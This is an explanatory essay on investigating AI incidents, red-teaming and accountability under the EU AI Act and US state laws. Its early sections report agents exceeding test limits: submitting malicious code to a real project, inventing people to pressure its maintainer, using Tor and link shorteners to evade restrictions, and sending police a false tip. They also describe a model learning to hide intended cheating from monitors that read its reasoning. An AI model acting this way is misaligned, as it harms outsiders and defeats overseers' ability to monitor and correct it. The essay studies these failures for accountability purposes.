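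Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company had made by the end of August. It had added automated monitors that read transcripts, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions as they happen and alerts a person. It had also set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

AISI discovered its own incident within about three days, using a different kind of record, network traffic. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. On 28 July its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.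 The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI detected the incident quickly partly by luck, because the agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub and the unusual traffic set off a general alarm. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that most testing could resume, after the institute had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not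 the models behave as expected.

The third disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less serious acts by Claude: it ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, accessed data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

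One form, which a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, contained a false tip about an unsolved murder. It began, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police had held the message since July but did not know where it came from. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had marked it as spam and that they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the practical effects of all these actions minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

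Someone has to read a log to detect an incident, and Anthropic's transcript of the January break-in went unread for about seven months. In the PyPI case, even prompt reading would not have been enough, because 15 machines had installed the malicious package by the time PyPI removed it, within an hour. A test like that needs a barrier that keeps the model away from outside systems and a monitor that can stop the model if the barrier fails. The firm's red team has a milder version of the same problem. Its copy of the assistant does not move money, but the testers should also check that it cannot email real customers.

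### A model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often keep this text in the log. It is attractive evidence because it appears to show why the model acted. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company based this on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

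To check the model's reasoning during the PyPI run, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to be real. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic asked the model at various points in the run whether its actions were having real effects, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when promised that the operators would not see the answer. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but its reasoning still did not reliably reflect the evidence.

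Järviniemi and colleagues found similar faults in the AISI transcripts. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human maintainer who used one would have the same file. The absence of a thought from a transcript is also unreliable evidence. Across the models they tested in simulations, explicit thoughts about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked.

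A model's bad reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read the log. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine written reasoning after a run. They would have caught the other incidents Anthropic examined but missed the PyPI one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Punishing a model for what it writes can make the text even less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI penalised a model in training for writing that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still often cheated, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought it was behaving much better. The researchers therefore recommended against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

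Investigators may also have less evidence in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving agent and found that many are weakening, some faster than expected.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping where it is available. At action 82, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. An investigator can see from this that the model had considered that the upload might reach the real PyPI, and can check its conclusion against the tool results. The firm may receive only a summary of its model's reasoning, since AI companies often withhold the full text. For the refusal on 14 May, the blank delivery date is better evidence than any explanation the model gave.

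### Sequence and cause

Even a complete and accurate log shows only the order of events, not whether one caused another. The internal research model in Anthropic's incidents stopped attacking immediately after it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs. The company concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

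Resampling is the method that comes closest to an experiment. Investigators cut a transcript at a chosen point, change one thing and let the model continue many times, with simulated tools in place of real ones. In one test, they added clearer evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test stayed at about 45%. When told explicitly that the server was live on the public internet, the model never attempted the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

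Järviniemi and colleagues got a similar result by editing the summary from which the model resumed its work. When they made 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even though it usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would do harm. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. This suggests that a direct prohibition affected the model's behaviour far more than the facts about the maintainer, which should have been enough to stop it.

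Comparing runs can also rule out simple explanations. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This probably contributed to the rule-breaking, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Resampling also has weaknesses. A rerun that starts partway through keeps the model's earlier actions, and the model may continue bad behaviour only because it had already begun. Simulated tools can return unrealistic answers, and Anthropic could not fully check the verdicts of the AI graders it used. Anthropic also searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

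The firm can try the same thing on a small scale. Its log shows an unusual combination before the refusal on 14 May: a new prompt and a blank delivery date. The AI company still offers the May release of its model, so the programmer resends the customer's email 20 times under each combination of prompt and delivery date and counts the refusals.

| | Delivery date blank | Delivery date filled in |
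|---|---|---|
| Prompt 23 (the old one) | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Prompt 24 (on trial) | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In these runs, the fault occurred only when the date was missing, and the new prompt made it far more likely. The programmer compares the two prompts and finds that someone shortening the instructions had cut a line telling the assistant to pass incomplete orders to support staff. He restores the line and changes the look-up tool to report a missing date as an error. The operations manager refunds the customer, then asks the programmer to search the log for other refusals that followed a blank delivery date.

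## Whether records make anyone accountable

On 14 May the assistant wrongly refused a customer a refund. She got her money because the operations manager chose to look into her complaint. If the manager had ignored it, the log would have contained the same entries, but the customer would not have got her money.

Accountability is a relation in which an identifiable actor has to explain its conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published a widely used version of this definition in 2007. Under it, the firm is accountable to its customer only if she, or a court or regulator acting on her complaint, can demand an explanation and penalize the firm if the explanation is poor.

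People who recommend traceability often assume that it makes organisations accountable. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. A record of what happened exists.
2. Someone outside the organisation can see it.
3. The record identifies the person responsible.
4. Someone can act on what it shows.

### From a record to a consequence

Organisations mostly keep the records that help their own staff, and an organisation that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to write things down. A record can also exist without anyone answering for what it shows. For example, an Anthropic transcript of a break-in went unread for about seven months.

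Access is usually a greater obstacle. The customer has only the assistant's reply. She doesn't know that the firm was trying out a new prompt that day, and the firm has no reason to tell her. A regulator could read the log for her, but it must be able to do so without the firm's consent.

An audit trail can lead people to blame the wrong person. Suppose a firm's records show that a programmer changed an AI system's instructions and that nobody else reviewed the wording. An outsider might blame the programmer, although the operations manager, not the programmer, could have delayed the release or paid for a reviewer. The records therefore have to show what each person had the authority to decide, as well as who made each change.

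Even a complete public record that names the right person changes little if nobody can impose a consequence. The customer could sue, but few people go to court over a €60 refund. If the firm had wrongly refused 300 customers, each would have the same weak reason to sue, and probably only a regulator or a group claim would hold the firm accountable. The power to impose consequences has to come from contracts or law, because keeping records does not create it.

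### Testing and records under the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on testing and records apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and AI that performs a safety function in a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk. The refund assistant fits neither category, so a tool that ranks job applicants, which falls under Annex III, is a better example here.

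The duties on Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Articles 9 and 15 require much of what red-teaming involves, though they never mention it by name. Under Article 9, a provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. It lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. White text in a CV telling the hiring tool to rank the applicant first would be such an input, and a provider could hardly show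 that its tool resists this attack without trying it. Neither article specifies how skilled the testers must be or how many attacks they must make.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation before release. The required contents include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so the file should contain names. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*.

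Logs have a much shorter minimum retention period. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, but for most systems the Act does not list the fields they must contain. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* says providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that deployers have the same minimum. If an applicant whom the hiring tool rejected in January learns in September that it was faulty, the provider must still have its test reports but may have deleted the log entry that would show what happened to her. She could argue that six months was too short for a hiring tool, but that would not recover a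 deleted entry.

If an authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the provider to hand over the documents that show the system complies with the Act and to give access to the logs under its control. The applicant has no such right, but she can complain to the authority, and Article 86 entitles her to have the employer explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects her. Under the amended Act, bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documents by asking the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, which must get them from the company if necessary.

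Some systems have a more powerful supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office. It now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, appoint outside experts and order a company to preserve data. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

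### Changes of role and reports of harm

A company can take on a provider's duties without building the system. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. If an online shoe shop bought the firm's email assistant and used it to rank job applicants, the shop would become a provider.

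The shop would then need information that only the firm has. The European Union strengthened this part of the Act in July. The original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing where relevant. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk system. The firm could do that with a sentence in its terms of sale, and the shop would then have to account for a system it could not fully examine.

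Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The definition, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with ten days for a death and two for critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, but must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. After the refusal on 14 May, the firm's programmer restored the missing line in the prompt as soon as he found it. After a serious incident, the provider of a hiring tool would have to tell the authorities before making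 such a change if it could hide the cause.

Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027. The July amendment did not postpone it, but it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until then.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers may use their own staff as testers. The duty covers the model, so it does not oblige anyone to test a prompt or refund tool that a firm adds to it.

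### Three state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate only developers of frontier models, which all three define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The comparison below uses AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of that law; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

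| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
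| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 |

A framework describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable risk that certain kinds of incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Each developer writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds. It must then follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

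The laws require an incident to be reported only if it involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not have qualified, because they caused no known injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU's definition is wider and can include serious harm to property.

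The public sees little of what developers report. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and provide for anonymised summaries instead. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

New York requires large developers to name three contacts who can answer official enquiries, but these contacts may have had no say in releasing a model. Illinois comes closer to identifying who is responsible, because the auditor must assess whether the company has designated senior staff to carry out its framework and given them enough power to do so.

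New York and Illinois cap the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover for most breaches. The state penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no such penalty if it fails to. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and neither state law gives an injured person a new right to sue, although other laws may.

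Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act were stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment the governor signed in March 2026 lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million. The final law also omitted the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new bill on third-party verification went to a Senate committee in May, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no later action.

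### Paperwork in place of safety

Critics of such laws worry that staff will spend time on documents instead of finding and fixing faults. In Illinois, for example, the auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's duties, above all the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer could pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The European Union has partly accepted that complying is a burden. Its July amendment describes compliance costs as higher than expected and drops a planned compulsory template for monitoring systems after release.

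The usual reply is that keeping good records requires doing the work they describe. A provider cannot honestly sign a test report without running the test, and a threshold written down beforehand is hard to lower after a bad result. In New York and Illinois, a large developer also risks a penalty for materially false statements about its compliance.

This reply is much stronger for test records than for frameworks. A framework mostly describes intentions, so an outsider can do little but read it. A test record concerns a particular product, so an inspector can repeat ten of the attacks and compare the results. The AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises. If authorities only read what companies send them, the critics will probably be right, because a well-written report on a weak test will pass.

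### Written findings as evidence in court

A company that records a fault creates evidence that it knew about the fault. The firm's audit trail contains a waiver showing that the operations manager turned automatic refunds back on before anyone had tested the refund log. If someone then altered the log and a business customer lost money, the customer's lawyer would show the waiver to the judge. A firm that had never thought about the log would have no such document.

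Lawyers may therefore advise a company to test less, report findings orally, or route them through the legal department so that legal privilege might keep them out of court. Any of these can prevent the programmer who has to fix a fault from learning about it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because there is no record of a test that was not run on a lawyer's advice.

Ignorance is a poor defence, because courts can find a company negligent for ignoring a risk it should have foreseen. Where Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies, failing to look for foreseeable risks is itself a breach. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software, requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. Records can also help a defendant. The firm's waiver, for example, is evidence of care because it lasted two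 weeks and required staff to compare the log with the bank account every evening.

These replies work best where testing is compulsory. The refund assistant is not high-risk, so the firm does not have to red-team it, and a cautious lawyer could still recommend against doing so. The state laws keep incident reports out of public-records requests, but they do not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own files. Lawmakers could protect findings more directly. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because such use would discourage repairs. A similar rule for faults that a company found and promptly repaired would remove much of the reason not to test, though it should not cover faults that the company found but did not repair.

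### Who chooses the testers

Testers are independent to the extent that the people whose work they test cannot choose them, pay them, limit what they examine or stop them from publishing. Few testers are fully independent by this measure. The programmer who attacked the refund assistant had not written its prompt, but he worked for the manager who wanted to release it.

Illinois deals with part of the problem by requiring outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to do so. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and must see unredacted versions of the company's published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish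 a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The developer may also require auditors to work on its premises and restrict what they write down or copy. These restrictions can protect secrets that would be dangerous to leak, but they also make it harder for auditors to support their conclusions if the developer disputes them.

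The EU mostly lets providers assess themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor. The arrangement for systems under the AI Office is more promising. When the law requires an outside assessment of one of these systems, the Commission assigns it to an approved body that acts on its behalf. The provider still pays for the assessment but no longer chooses the assessor.

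Companies can reasonably reply that insiders often find more, because they know the code and can test every week. They also point out that few outsiders have the skill to test a frontier model. Both points support having inside testers as well as outside ones. An inside team is the best source of findings, but a buyer or regulator has much less reason to believe it when it reports finding nothing.

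### Access and legal protection for outsiders

Researchers without a contract face more risk than auditors. A provider's terms of service may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, so someone who discovers a jailbreak and reports it may lose their account. In some countries they may also face a claim under computer misuse law. Majumdar and colleagues' proposal to protect people who test in good faith would address these risks.

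The state laws offer freelance testers very little protection. Anyone can report a critical safety incident, but in Illinois the whistleblower protections cover only employees, mainly those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A freelance tester who reported one would have to rely on other laws.

The European Union has recognised one case in which a test could itself be illegal. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, including general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against it. A provider has to try to defeat its own safeguards to learn whether they work. The amendment's explanatory text says that legitimate red-teaming can fall under an exception, but the exception depends on each country's criminal law, so the same test could carry different legal risks in different member states.

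The amendment also bans systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it has no matching exception for testing such systems. Testers can avoid the problem by using pictures of people who have explicitly agreed to the test or who do not exist.

### The dispute over the EU delay

The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for AI in Annex I products. According to its explanatory text, the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what counted as adequate resistance to attack, and some would have paid for work that the standards later made useless. Companies would also have kept records without an authority in place to question them, so the duties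 would have done little to make them accountable.

People assessed by these systems in the meantime have less protection. A job applicant rejected by an AI tool in early 2027 cannot count on the provider having kept logs, tested the tool against attack or written the required documentation. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply, but she may find it hard to prove a breach without those records.

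Some of the effect could be permanent, because the duties do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to private employers for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to meet them all. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

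Defenders of the delay can answer that AI products change quickly, so few will keep the exemption for long, which is probably true of tools built on language models. But the exemption also gives providers a reason to describe a large update as a small one, or to put off a redesign that would make a tool safer. Although the amendment's stated aim is to simplify the rules without reducing protection, it does reduce protection for people assessed by high-risk systems before December 2027. For people assessed by unchanged older systems after that date, the reduction could last as long as those systems remain in use.

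## What proportionate safeguards mean for a small organisation

The July amendment to the EU AI Act also made some duties lighter for smaller companies, on the ground that obligations should be proportionate. Safeguards can be proportionate to the harm a system could do, or to the staff and money of the organisation applying them. Both senses lead to light safeguards for a small firm with a fairly harmless product, but they conflict when the firm builds something that can do serious damage.

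### One firm, two products

Suppose the 12-person firm starts selling a second product, a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. It uses the same language model as the refund assistant, and the same programmers maintain both. One buyer is a supermarket chain that receives 30,000 applications a year.

| | Refund assistant | Applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the firm | 12 | 12 |
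| People affected | The firm's own customers | Everyone who applies to an employer that uses it |
| A typical serious error | A wrong decision about €100 or less | A qualified person loses the chance of a job |
| Who is likely to notice | The customer, or staff checking the bank account | Possibly nobody |
| Can the firm put it right? | Yes, usually with a payment | Rarely, because someone else has the job |
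| Main duty under the AI Act | Tell customers they are dealing with AI | The full set of high-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 |

The two products need very different safeguards because they can do different amounts of harm, even though the firm has the same means to protect against both. If the ranking tool wrongly marks down 2% of the supermarket's applicants, it harms 600 people a year, most of whom will never learn why nobody called them. The firm also has less incentive to look for faults in the ranking tool, because a misjudged applicant costs it nothing unless somebody complains. A false refund costs the firm money, so it has a good reason to look for the fault even if no law requires it.

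The AI Act classifies systems by their use, not by the size of the company that makes them, so the ranking tool counts as high-risk and the refund assistant does not. When preparing the law, the European Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Chatbots face a light requirement to make clear that the customer is not talking to a person.

A recruiter who receives 2,000 applications and reads only the top 100 has rejected the other 1,900 on the tool's advice, even if the supermarket says that its recruiters make the decisions. Under Article 14, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, the firm must design the tool so that recruiters can override it and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. The firm could, for example, add a few low-ranked CVs to each shortlist at random, so that recruiters see some of the people the tool would have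 excluded.

### How the EU adjusts duties to size

An organisation's size matters only after the Act has classified a system as high-risk. Under the EU's standard definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a microenterprise fewer than ten, with lower financial limits. The amendment extended relief to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million. The Commission estimated that this would benefit another 8,250 companies.

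| Relief for high-risk systems | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation form (Article 11) | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management scaled to size (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some quality management duties (Article 63) | Yes, if independent of other companies | No |
| Lower ceiling on fines (Article 99) | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices |
| Priority access to an EU-level sandbox (Article 57) | Yes | Yes |

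Lawmakers made these changes to avoid a sudden jump in duties when a growing company stops being an SME, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They also extended Article 63, which had covered only microenterprises. With 12 staff, the firm would previously have been three people too large for that relief. It could still lose the relief if a larger company bought a stake in it, generally of 25% or more, because firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises are excluded.

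The simplified documentation form would probably save the firm the most writing. An SME may use it to supply the information that Annex IV of the Act requires, and outside assessors must accept it, but the firm must still cover every required element. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued the form, and the amendment sets no deadline for it. Another of the Act's forms is still only a draft, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A company that wants to simplify its documentation must use the official form, so for now the firm has to work from the full list in Annex IV.

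Article 17 requires written procedures on 13 subjects, including how often the provider tests, how it manages data and which staff are responsible for what. A provider may scale these to its size but must keep the "degree of rigour" that compliance requires. The Commission still has to produce guidelines on which parts an SME may simplify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, simplified quality management does not exempt a company from the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, logs, resistance to attack and incident reports. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes a draft European standard of October 2025 that turns Article 17 into controls an auditor can check, which gives companies some idea of what assessors will look for.

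The firm can reasonably write a one-page procedure and give one person several roles, but having fewer staff doesn't reduce the amount of testing it needs. Suppose it wants to know whether an applicant's name affects the ranking. It submits pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name and checks whether both make the shortlist. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 pairs without a difference in outcome to be 95% confident that the name changes the outcome in fewer than 1% of cases. A company with 12,000 staff would need the same number. With 30 such pairs, the firm could rule out only rates above about 10%.

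### Fines and sandboxes

For most breaches, the Act limits fines to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. If the firm's turnover is €1.5 million, its maximum fine is €45,000. This limit keeps one mistake from bankrupting the firm, but it is small compared with common estimates of compliance costs. An authority can also order a product off the market, which is a stronger threat because it would end the firm's income from the ranking tool.

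A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before release. SMEs can take part free of charge. This could give the firm some of the outside scrutiny it can't afford. Each EU country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). That is four months before the duties on ranking tools begin. Several countries may share a sandbox.

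The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, but only for the systems it supervises, most of which run on their provider's own model. The firm buys its model from another company, so it would probably have to apply to a national sandbox. ACT (2026), a trade association that lobbied for the amendment, complains that the entry requirements and benefits of the EU-level sandbox are still unclear.

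### What is known about costs and practice

The best-known estimate of compliance costs is less reliable than its precision suggests. *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs* (Młodawski and Wolniak, 2025) reports that a 50-person company would spend roughly €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one AI system. It attributes the figure to the Commission's impact assessment for the 2021 proposal of the Act, so the figure is a forecast based on a draft law, not a record of what any company has paid. ACT also puts the cost of one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros, but this isn't independent confirmation because ACT relies on Commission impact assessments too. ACT's members would also benefit if lawmakers believed the cost was high.

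There is even less evidence on what small firms do in practice. Młodawski and Wolniak cite figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, showing that among companies with fewer than 250 employees, the share experimenting with AI doubled over four years. They also interviewed people at five Polish start-ups with 10 to 60 staff. These teams weighed each governance task against product deadlines, cash and investors' expectations, and founders often wanted to deal with the largest risks first. Earlier surveys cited in the paper found that small firms consider standards valuable but overwhelming, and put off the work until late in development, when changes cost more.

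The five interviews make that account believable but can't show how common it is. The paper's main demonstration is weaker evidence because it is hypothetical. In it, FinPay, a 40-person credit-scoring company, produces a 17-page technical file by keeping its compliance documents alongside its code. FinPay's developers find the process natural and its managers value the records, but these reactions are part of the hypothetical, so they are not evidence that the method works. Młodawski and Wolniak acknowledge that they have not yet measured time or cost, and that a light approach may not be enough for high-risk uses such as recruitment screening.

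Neither the interviews nor the Eurostat trend measured how often small firms attack their own products before release. Claims that lighter duties would improve or worsen testing are therefore based mostly on reasoning about incentives.

### The case for lighter duties, and the case against

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Writing a procedure for handling incidents takes about as long for a product with 100 users as for one with 100,000. If the lower estimate of €216,000 applied to companies of every size, it would come to €18,000 per employee at the 12-person firm and about €43 at a company with 5,000 staff. The real difference is probably smaller, because a large company has more people to coordinate, but the larger company would have to spend €90 million to match the smaller firm's cost per employee.

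A small firm also lacks specialists. At the 12-person firm, the programmers who would write the technical file also fix the product's faults, so paperwork takes time away from safety work more directly than at a company with a compliance department.

Heavy duties may also drive small suppliers out of the market. If only three large companies could afford to sell ranking tools, the same fault could exclude an applicant from most employers in a city. With 30 suppliers, an applicant misjudged by one tool would have a better chance with the next employer, unless the tools all relied on the same model.

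However, large companies do not behave as if regulation mainly protects them from competition. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, reports that big technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time. They may have wanted to reduce their own costs, even if that also helped smaller rivals. But a general delay also relieves large companies, so relief for small firms alone would do more to help them compete.

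The main argument against lighter duties is that the harm doesn't depend on the supplier's size. An applicant who loses a job to a faulty ranking is no better off because 12 people built the tool. Small suppliers can also serve very large customers, as the firm does with the supermarket. If the law required less testing from small suppliers, a large employer could buy from one and expose 30,000 people a year to a less tested product. The exception would also be wide, since most companies in the EU are SMEs. According to Haynes, some civil society organisations saw the whole amendment as a retreat from hard-won rights.

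Defenders of lighter duties can reply that the employer has its own duties, whatever its supplier's size. It must monitor the tool, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties help once the tool is running, but a supermarket is poorly placed to discover a hidden fault in software it didn't write. The tool may have ranked thousands of people before the supermarket notices a pattern.

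The two sides disagree less once they separate testing from paperwork. Fixed costs and a lack of specialists justify giving small firms shorter forms, free advice and ready-made templates, but not accepting a test with 30 pairs of CVs when 300 are necessary. The EU's compromise makes roughly this distinction. Its main weakness is that the help is late, so the firm knows when its duties begin but doesn't yet have the form. ACT is an interested party, but its complaint about missing templates and tools is fair, and it is right that postponing a duty doesn't make it cheaper to meet.

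A firm that still can't afford the tests a product needs can build a less dangerous product. It could sell software that schedules interviews but leaves the ranking to recruiters, or lower the refund assistant's limit from €100 to €30. Some useful tools would then come only from larger companies. That is a loss, but otherwise job applicants would bear the risk of inadequately tested software.

### What a builder can inherit from its model supplier

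The firm doesn't have to test everything itself, because its AI supplier has already tested the underlying model, often with specialists the firm couldn't hire. The firm can rely on a supplier's test result if the supplier tested the release the firm uses, with the same safeguards, and if nothing the firm has added is likely to change the result.

| Subject | What the supplier's tests can tell the firm | The firm's own tests: refund assistant | The firm's own tests: ranking tool |
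|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons | Most of what it needs to know | A few spot checks | A few spot checks |
| Instructions | How reliably the model follows instructions in general | Can a customer talk it out of the refund rules? | Does it apply the employer's criteria and no others? |
| Data | How well the model resists hidden text in general | Hidden text in emails; an out-of-date policy | Hidden text in CVs; the effect of names, ages and career gaps |
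| Tools and permissions | Almost nothing about tools the firm wrote | Does the refund tool reject forbidden payments? | Can it reject an applicant before a recruiter sees the CV? |
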